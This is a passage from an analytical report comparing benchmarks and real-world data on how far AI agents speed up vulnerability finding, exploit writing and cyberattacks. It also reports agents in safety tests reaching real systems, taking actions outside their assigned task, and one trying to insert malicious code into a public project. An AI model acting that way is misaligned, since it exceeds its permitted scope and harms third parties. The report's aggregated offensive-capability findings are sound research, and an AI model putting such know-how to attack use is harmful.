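OpenAI and Anthropic later used an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws. OpenAI kept the test environment offline to make cheating harder. Astra scored 42.4 percent, or about 368 flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If the estimate of how many flaws are exploitable also holds for this version, Astra exploited about two thirds of the exploitable ones. OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could work, so a better model doesn't explain all of the increase from 17.5 percent.

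Mythos 5.1 also did better on this version than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic had each model judge its own exploits, a weaker check than Wang and colleagues used.

### Whether exploit writing moved fastest

Epoch AI tried to measure the pace of change by combining into a single index about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. It fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and checked how far new models were from it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

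Both models were probably ahead of schedule, but the intervals overlap, so the index measures the gap between them with less certainty than ExploitBench does. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few difficult tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI also found that some people who saw no difference between the two models were relying on an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

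Another of those difficult tests, SCONE-bench, covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues ran a new version based on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Dollar totals are an unreliable measure of skill, because one contract that holds a lot of money can outweigh several that hold little. The agents also had to find the flaws themselves, so the test doesn't measure exploit writing alone.

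Epoch AI's index can show that exploit writing sped up, but not that it advanced faster than bug finding, because Epoch AI had no comparable measure of bug finding. In June, the best models were already near the maximum score on every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code.

An internal Anthropic test comes closer because it scores both abilities on the same targets. It uses about 830 fuzzing entry points from 228 OSS-Fuzz projects. The agent gets a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be. It earns some credit for causing a memory error and more for each step towards control of the program. The table also includes results from a second Anthropic test, described below.

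| Model | Caused a memory error (OSS-Fuzz targets) | Targets with the top exploit score (OSS-Fuzz targets) | Full exploits in 250 attempts (Firefox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

The three models were almost equally good at finding memory errors, but Mythos 5.1 reached the top exploit score on about four times as many targets as Opus 5. This is the most direct evidence that models have recently improved faster at writing exploits than at finding bugs.

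The models may all have stopped near 80 percent simply because the remaining targets contained no flaw within reach. That would weaken this conclusion, because the test could no longer detect an improvement in bug finding. Recent progress also doesn't show agents' total contribution, since an ability they already had by 2025 can still be their largest contribution over older tools. The top exploit score also remained rare. Mythos 5.1 achieved it on about 2 percent of the targets but caused memory errors in nearly four fifths of its trials, even though Google's fuzzers test these programs continuously.

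The Firefox test shows how much the starting point matters. The agent receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and has to write an exploit. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98 percent of attempts. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2 percent but wrote a full exploit in only 52.4 percent. The agents could choose which crashes to develop, so Mythos 5.1's 245 successes may rely on far fewer than 50 different flaws. The test also leaves out Firefox's process sandbox, which would normally contain an attack like this.

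Anthropic released the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an improvement in finding vulnerabilities, so progress at that stage has not stopped.

### Known flaws

Critics can point out that both public benchmarks use flaws that people had already found and fixed. People had also published accounts of how to exploit some of the V8 flaws. An agent that only reproduces old exploits would save an expert time but do nothing new.

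Benchmarks that use known vulnerabilities still measure an ability that matters, because an exploit for a patched vulnerability works on machines without the patch. But these benchmarks left it uncertain whether agents could exploit a vulnerability without published work to draw on.

Later results are good evidence against this objection. Besides the newer V8 set, OpenAI tested Astra on 22 programs or components similar to ones the company uses internally, such as file parsers and software that filters outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, for which Astra had no published exploits to copy. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. The sample is small, though, and OpenAI chose the targets.

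### Supplied hints

Both benchmarks also give the agent a large part of the answer. ExploitBench provides the patch, which is a realistic hint because attackers can often read patches too. ExploitGym provides an input that triggers the vulnerability, which is a bigger help because producing such an input is the task CyberGym tests.

The Anthropic results suggest that such help matters a lot. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98 percent of attempts when it started with a collection of crashes, and on about 2 percent of targets when it started with nothing. The two tests differ in other ways, most importantly in how many of the flaws are exploitable, so the whole gap can't be attributed to hints.

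In one test, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and well defended. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had web access, the source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents.

Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

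These two successes show that an agent can do the whole job from source code to a working exploit, but OpenAI gives no success rate across a larger set of targets, so we can't tell how often it would succeed. People also helped by noticing the missing defences, although Astra might have succeeded just as well if they had given it the official release from the start.

Source code is also a hint, and attackers often don't have it. OpenAI tested how well Astra could work out what a program does from its compiled form alone, using 262 examples built from 19 private programs. With four attempts at each, Astra fully solved 99.2 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result suggests that missing source code is becoming less of an obstacle, though the test measured how well Astra understood the programs, not whether it could exploit them.

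### Few kinds of target

In May, nearly all the evidence came from open-source software, and most of it involved memory errors in C and C++ programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ExploitGym doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android. SCONE-bench adds smart contracts, which are tiny compared with a browser.

The best evidence on other targets comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prescribed method. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others involve exploiting a known one in a realistic system. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

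| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It found a flaw in one widely used database system that would let a stranger read and change any data without logging in. Agents can therefore exploit a wider range of targets than the public benchmarks cover. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so how difficult people find a challenge is a poor predictor of whether agents can exploit it.

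### Defences

When Wang and colleagues restored the standard defences in May, Mythos Preview's successful exploits fell by 71 percent, from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell by 82 percent, from 120 to 21. The true losses may have been a little smaller, because each model had only one new attempt at each task and might have succeeded at some of the failed tasks on a second.

The defences were much less effective against the stronger models than against the rest. With the defences on, four of the seven models tested had no successes left, but Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes in V8, and GPT-5.5 kept eight of its 22 in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview had also exploited 18 flaws in ExploitBench, which had its defences on throughout, so its success didn't depend on weakened targets.

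Astra's later results on ExploitBench and the newer V8 flaws show further progress against V8's own defences, but they don't show that an agent can take over a computer through a browser. OpenAI notes that the benchmark is not a full browser. Cheng and colleagues compare running code inside V8 to controlling a single tab, and an attacker would still have to get past the browser's outer sandbox. The expert-led test is more relevant to whether an agent can do this, because Astra got past that sandbox in an official release. OpenAI gave the model its highest cybersecurity risk rating, Critical, partly because of such results.

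Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), and Astra solved none of the seven elite challenges. The results may differ because OpenAI gave the model web access, dozens of helpers and 41 hours in total on the browser, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The two companies' choice of targets could also explain the difference. Defences no longer reliably stop the best agents, but the published results don't show how often a well-protected target would still stop them.

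## The case that the limits now lie in putting exploits to use

A file that takes over the imaginary photo viewer on a test machine must still work on someone else's device before it is useful in an attack. Supporters of the fourth position argue that this last step now limits attackers more than any shortage of flaws or exploits does.

An exploit must meet several requirements to be useful to an attacker. It must be reliable, because a failed attempt may crash the viewer and alert its owner. It must work on the versions its intended victims run. It must reach those victims, who in the viewer's case must also open the file. It must then succeed before security software or staff can intervene. Finally, someone must want what it offers, and even an excellent exploit may go unused if no target of interest runs the program it attacks.

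The first four requirements multiply. Let v be the share of intended victims who run a vulnerable version, d the chance that a victim receives and opens the file, r the chance that the exploit then works, and u the chance that nobody stops the attack in time:

chance of success against one target = v × d × r × u

If these are 40, 10, 90 and 50 percent, the chance is 1.8 percent. Making the exploit perfectly reliable would raise it only to 2 percent. A spy who wants one particular official's data will therefore probably fail. A criminal who sends the same file to 10,000 people can expect about 180 victims, so these limits matter much less to attackers who don't care whom they hit.

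Even people who worry about AI-written exploits accept part of this argument. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that a real campaign also takes time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They add that exploit writing has historically been the step with the greatest shortage of experts.

### How many flaws attackers use

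VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, saw no surge in attacks in the first half of 2026. If attackers mainly lacked flaws and exploits, a surge in both should lead to more attacks. Garrity traced 1,061 published vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, and 14 of them (1.3 percent) had confirmed attacks. VulnCheck's decoys, real vulnerable machines that it puts online to observe attackers, recorded attacks on four of the 14.

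The figures for Project Glasswing alone are even lower. Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings, of which Garrity could match 126 to published entries and only one to a confirmed attack. The total is a poor basis for comparison because most of the findings were still private. The 126 published flaws are a fairer basis, but one attack is too few to calculate a reliable rate.

Across all software, VulnCheck found first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in those six months, 10 percent more than in the previous six, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4 percent, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. Garrity concludes that AI's impact has been "real but modest". VulnCheck sells a service that helps customers decide which flaws they can safely put off fixing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Rapid7,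 another security company, also reported that the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady, at 40 in the second quarter, while disclosures rose sharply.

The 1.3 and 1.4 percent figures are less comparable than they seem. The 1.4 percent figure divides all flaws with new evidence of attack, including some published many years ago, by the number published in those six months. The 1.3 percent figure follows one group of mostly recent flaws, many of which attackers have had little time to use. Garrity's totals imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the half-year, and attackers used roughly 200 of them, or about 0.6 percent, within 31 days of publication. AI-found flaws could therefore be more attractive to attackers than other flaws of the same age, though their ages vary too much to tell. The 1.3 percent figure is also based on only 14 attacked flaws out of 1,061. If the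 1,061 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

Counts of exploited flaws also depend heavily on who is looking for attacks. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 exploited flaws for the same half-year, compared with VulnCheck's 495, and counts 82 on the US government's list. A third of the flaws VulnCheck counted were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and Patchstack, which specializes in that area, was the company that most often reported an attack first. A quiet attack on a few chosen targets may never appear on any list.

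Flashpoint's figures are some of the best evidence for the fourth position. Of the 21,667 flaws it recorded in the half-year, about 4,100 (19 percent) already had public or functional exploit code. Even if all 239 exploited flaws were among them, attackers would have used only about 6 percent of the flaws for which code existed. Some of that code may be unreliable or only cause a crash, but the gap is so large that a shortage of exploits can't be the main reason most flaws go unused.

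The counts could be low for two other reasons, even if exploits are easy to put to use. Attackers may already have as many old flaws and stolen passwords as they need. They may also have lacked the best models, since only Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview and VulnCheck's data end less than three months after Project Glasswing launched. Garrity acknowledges that exploitation could rise as such models spread, and that evidence of attacks often appears long after a flaw is published.

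*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the autumn software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had still not seen exploitation grow to match the number of new flaws.

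### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

Critics of the fourth position point out that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. They argue that attackers should not be getting faster if putting exploits to use is such an obstacle.

The full distribution, which Garrity also gives, is more informative than the median.

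| From publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

(The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published entry.)

The share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the end of the first month hardly changed, from 38.0 percent in 2025 to 38.6 percent in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than two years old. This can happen even if attackers don't exploit any individual flaw sooner. When the number of published flaws grows quickly, recent flaws make up more of the total, so attackers who choose at random will use newer flaws on average.

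The second row is more worrying. VulnCheck counted 80 flaws with first evidence of attack 1 to 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, so the rate nearly doubled. If AI were helping attackers turn new disclosures into exploits, the effect should appear in this row. But the share attacked on or before publication day fell by almost as much as the second row's share rose, and earlier publication could explain part of both changes. If a catalogue entry appears a week sooner, the same attack can move from the first row to the second. The first row's share also varies from year to year. It was 23.6 percent in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), almost the same as in the first half of 2026.

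Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, reports a much more alarming figure. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, gives its mean time-to-exploit as minus seven days, and explains this as meaning that attackers often use flaws a week before a patch exists. The average is negative because it includes zero-day attacks, which count as negative numbers when they start before the patch. A few long-running zero-day attacks can have a large effect. Suppose attackers use nine flaws 10 days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch:

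(9 × 10 − 160) / 10 = −7

The mean is minus seven days, although nine of the 10 attacks came after the patch and the median is plus 10 days. Mandiant's figure therefore shows that zero-day attacks are a serious problem, but not how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after its patch appears. The figure comes from Mandiant's annual report for 2026, so much of the activity it covers probably predates Mythos Preview.

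### The cost of exploiting a patched flaw

Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly Anthropic's models write exploits. They gave the models 21 Windows kernel patches from January and February 2026, all later than the models' training data. The models had no source code, so they worked from the compiled program and Microsoft's short public descriptions. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

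Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash the system within six hours and wrote full exploits for eight. Those eight exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. No other model wrote a full exploit, although Claude Opus 4.8 came close several times. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and wrote an exploit for one, so ratings that assume human attackers may need to change.

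The researchers compared these times with how fast Windows users install patches. Microsoft's automatic update service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices, and does not force a restart until day 11. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update. In a 2020 Mandiant study, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used.

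The Firefox results were similar. Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 patched flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, and its first exploit took just under an hour. The median gap between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users was 19 days. An attacker watching that code would have had plenty of time to write an exploit, even though Mozilla updates its browser unusually fast.

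These results leave out much of what an attack requires. The Windows flaws only let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain full control of it, so an attacker would first need to get that limited access another way. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The $2,000 estimate covers model fees but not the labour of the researchers who prepared the tests, which makes the study's claim that an operator would need "no specialized expertise" less certain.

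Saving time on one step also has a limited effect on the whole:

time to attack = time to write the exploit + time for everything else

If writing an exploit took 30 days and the rest of the attack took 20, cutting the writing to one day would shorten the total from 50 days to 21. A 30-fold speedup in exploit writing would make the whole attack only about twice as fast, and further progress in writing could save at most one more day. The progress that the third position describes could therefore make the fourth position true.

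### Why the measures disagree

The three measures of speed use different clocks and different flaws.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity's median of 80 days | A flaw's catalogue entry appears | First evidence of a real attack | 495 flaws with new evidence of attack, of any age |
| Mandiant's mean of minus seven days | A patch appears | First known attack | Exploited flaws, including zero-days |
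| Xiao and colleagues' result of hours | A model receives the patch | An exploit works on a test machine | 21 Windows flaws and 18 Firefox flaws |

All three can be correct at once. An agent might exploit a patched flaw in hours while most attackers wait months to use it, and attacks on other flaws might begin before any patch exists. Attackers have no reason to hurry if many victims are slow to update, and some of the delay in VulnCheck's data is the time it takes anyone to notice an attack.

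None of the measures isolates AI as the cause. VulnCheck and Mandiant can date an attack but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model to prepare it. Garrity links the large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to another change, in which companies began assigning many more catalogue entries to WordPress plugins. Xiao and colleagues isolate what a model can do, but their experiment can't show whether real attackers did the same.

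### The PHP flaws

An October 2026 case shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of attacks. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

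By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The flaws were very attractive to attackers and someone had a working exploit, so this fits the view that turning exploits into widespread attacks is hard. It fits equally well with a successful defence, since site owners had unusually prominent warnings and some took drastic precautions. Five days is also short compared with VulnCheck's median of 80.

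### Simulated networks without defenders

Cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks and defence, test more of an operation than exploit benchmarks do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

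The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in ways that matter for the fourth position. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

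A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times and never finished Cooling Tower. Performance was still improving when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

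Irregular's CyScenarioBench likewise tests whether an agent can carry out an operation from beginning to end, including planning and recovering from failed steps. Only runs completed in full count toward the score. Irregular told Epoch AI, which collected most of the earlier scores, that results from different companies are comparable.

| Model | Share of runs completed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
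| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Irregular reports scores for the two newest OpenAI models, and Astra's was more than double its predecessor's, so agents have been improving at running operations as well as writing exploits. Irregular also ran 22 shorter challenges, some about avoiding detection, and Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. A model that succeeds once in several attempts may still be too unreliable for an attacker who must avoid being noticed.

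### Simulated networks with defenders

Attacking agents succeeded much less often when they faced defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking agents on several simulated networks, including some of military grade. Without defenders, the agents succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the network. With AI agents defending the networks, the attackers succeeded 0 to 55 percent of the time.

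Those defending agents made some of the same security mistakes as human teams. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on login credentials, so better exploits alone might not have helped the attackers much. Good monitoring mattered most in these contests.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) similarly concluded that the models of the time were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Agents could find and exploit flaws, but often overlooked less obvious ways in, performed inconsistently between runs and failed to follow up after an initial success. They also fell for honeypots, traps set to expose intruders, and left signs that could alert defenders.

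This is the most direct experimental support for the fourth position, because it concerns the requirements that exploit benchmarks leave out. But both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, and later results have weakened one part of their argument.

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in, so the models had to find routes the designers hadn't intended. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

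Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of reliability on this network. If the runs were independent and the true success rate were 78 percent, a perfect result would happen only about one time in 20:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The true rate is therefore probably higher. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. These results make inconsistency between runs, one of the main weaknesses in the June study, a much less convincing limit for the newest models.

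Zero Energy still had no security team watching, and Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that apply to the public version. The result shows that passive defences on a corporate network may not stop these models, but it doesn't show how the models would fare against people who notice an intrusion and respond. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as changing the risks for every organization, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the agency advised organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

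### Attacks on real systems

Agents have also reached real systems by accident. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In one UK institute test, agents took 19 actions outside their assigned task, and one tried to add malicious code to a public project, but a human reviewer rejected it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

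Deliberate attacks provide better evidence about what limits attackers, and by late November that evidence had begun to change. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organizations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent software built for authorized security testing, often with cheap open models. They reportedly used one such tool in an October breach of the European Commission.

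None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC found that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets. This is what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift, and it occurred at the stage that the fourth position treats as the bottleneck. It did not depend on agents finding new flaws or writing difficult exploits.

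The NCSC describes these attackers' activity as noisy and easy to spot, but warns that this may change if toolmakers start to prioritize stealth. It also says ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Agents that attack weak targets cheaply can therefore cause a sharp rise in incidents while well-defended organizations remain difficult to attack.

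## How far results for different stages can be compared

The four positions are based on success rates from tests that differ in almost every respect. GPT-5.4 caused a crash in two thirds of the tasks in one test and wrote exploits for 6 percent of the flaws in another, but those figures alone don't show which stage it has changed more. Ranking the stages requires knowing how a gain at each one affects the whole attack and whether the published scores measure those gains on the same scale.

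### How gains at different stages combine

Suppose an attacker starts with no known flaw and has to complete all four stages in turn. The chance of ending up with a usable attack is the product of four success rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of finding a given flaw, p₂ the chance of confirming it once found, p₃ the chance of exploiting it once confirmed, and p₄ the chance of making that exploit usable on real targets.

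In an invented example, an agent finds 80 percent of 1,000 flaws, confirms 90 percent of those, writes exploits for 2 percent of the confirmed flaws and turns half of those exploits into usable attacks. This gives 7.2 usable attacks on average. Finding 95 percent of the flaws would raise the average only to 8.6, and finding all of them would raise it to 9. Increasing the exploit-writing rate tenfold, to 20 percent, would instead raise it to 72.

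Uplift multiplies across stages in the same way. If u is a stage's success rate with an agent divided by its success rate with older tools, the overall uplift is u₁ × u₂ × u₃ × u₄. Where older tools succeeded 80 percent of the time, an agent can multiply the success rate by at most 1.25. This favours the third position, because older tools were very weak at writing exploits. But fuzzers rarely detect logic flaws, so the uplift in finding those could be very large too.

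Some people need only some of the factors in the product. An attacker who starts from a patched flaw can ignore p₁ and p₂, and a maintainer who only wants to repair the program can ignore p₃ and p₄.

Scores from separate benchmarks shouldn't be used in the formula, because each rate after the first has to apply to the flaws that passed the previous stage, and benchmark designers choose their own flaws for each test. That choice can greatly affect the rate, as with Mythos 5.1, which had an exploit rate of 98 percent on Firefox and 2 percent on the OSS-Fuzz targets.

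### Three models on two tests

Three models were tested on both CyberGym-E2E, where an agent has to find and trigger a flaw, and ExploitGym, where it has to exploit one. Shi et al. and Wang et al. report the scores.

| Model | Finding: caused a confirmed crash (920 tasks) | Exploiting: successes (898 tasks) | Exploiting: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 12 | 1.3% |
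| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 54 | 6.0% |

The best model scored 1.7 times as high as the worst in finding vulnerabilities and 4.5 times as high in exploiting them. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between these ratios. If the tasks were random samples, a rough 95 percent interval would be 1.6 to 1.9 for finding and 2.4 to 8.4 for exploiting. Opus 4.6 ranked last in finding and second in exploiting, but it led Gemini in exploiting by only three tasks, too few to be strong evidence of a difference between them.

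The comparison looks different on other scales. In percentage points, the models were much further apart in finding (28 points) than in exploiting (5 points). Their odds of success (successes per failure) differed 3.2-fold in finding and 4.7-fold in exploiting. Ratios of success rates are the right measure for the product formula, but they depend on how hard each test is. In finding, no model could have scored more than 2.5 times as high as Opus 4.6, because that would have meant a score above 100 percent. Harder flaws would have allowed a larger ratio.

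These ratios also compare models with each other, while the first and third positions concern what agents add to older tools. Models could be nearly equal at finding bugs either because they are all already far better than a fuzzer or because none of them is.

### Following the same flaws through several steps

ExploitBench avoids some of these problems because it follows the same 41 flaws from a trigger to full control, with the same hints and limits throughout. Readers can use Lee and Brumley's counts to calculate how often each model completed a step after completing the one before.

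| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 27 of 41 (66%) | 1.4 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 2.0 |
| Got access outside the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 3.9 |
| Ran its own code | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0 of 2 | – |

For Mythos Preview, the product formula gives:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.86 ≈ 0.44

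This matches its overall result of 18 flaws out of 41. The gap between the two models grew at each step until GPT-5.5 had too few flaws left for a useful comparison. The flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the later steps were probably easier, so the gaps at those steps might have been even larger on equally hard flaws.

Recent models seem to differ more in writing exploits than in triggering flaws, and this is stronger evidence of that than the comparison of two separate benchmarks. It is not evidence of how well they find flaws, because the agent receives the patch at the start.

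### What more time and money buy

A score depends on the budget as well as the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the $10 limit, Opus 4.6's score for finding vulnerabilities rose from 39.7 to 66.3 percent, almost level with GPT-5.4. Budgets also changed how the older models ranked. The table shows how often each of these older models completed the whole task, from finding a flaw to writing a working patch, within 90 minutes.

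| Model | $1 per task | $2 per task | $5 per task | $10 per task | No spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | – |

Opus 4.5 did worst of the four with a $1 limit, largely because its tokens cost more. Without a limit, it did better than any of the others did with $10. Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved beyond $5.

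When Wang and colleagues allowed up to six hours per task on ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 stayed at about 15 successful exploits despite the extra time, while Mythos Preview's total had not clearly levelled off by the end.

Opus 4.6 therefore found many more bugs when given more money, but wrote almost no additional exploits when given more time. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview show that this difference between finding bugs and writing exploits doesn't hold for every model. A larger budget seems to help when the remaining tasks are just beyond what a model has managed so far, which can happen at either stage.

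The two tests also had different budgets. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 cost an average of $25 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $22, both more than twice the limit in CyberGym-E2E, so a smaller budget does not explain their low exploit scores.

No single kind of limit is fair to every model. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than cost or time because prices differ widely between companies and a slow connection can use up a time limit. On ExploitGym, the average number of calls to the model per task ranged from 54 to 444 under the same two-hour limit. But a limit on turns ignores cost, which matters to anyone paying for an attack. On ExploitBench, cost varied more than 200-fold between models.

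Someone with several models could also do better than any one model's score. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws on ExploitGym in the main test, but all the models together exploited 239 when the six-hour runs are included.

### The effect of the scaffold

Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the model. In CyberGym-E2E, Sonnet 4.5 caused a confirmed crash in 18.1 percent of tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code and 9.3 percent with OpenHands, another scaffold. This 1.9-fold difference is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three models above. Shi and colleagues found that OpenHands often read entire files when a targeted search would have been enough, so it ran out of context space sooner. In both tests, each of the three models ran in its own company's scaffold, which makes their scores more consistent but doesn't separate the model's effect from the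 scaffold's.

Lee and Brumley tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. They ran each model in a plain, uniform scaffold, then again with automatic prompts to submit its work or keep going. The prompts raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. They lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. With the prompts, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on more flaws (27 instead of 21) but wrote full exploits for fewer (16 instead of 18).

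With OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.5 gained some control on 20 flaws and produced one full exploit, at about a fifth of the cost. The choice of scaffold therefore made a large difference in the middle stages, but it did not come close to closing the gap in full exploits between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

### Why the scores have no common scale

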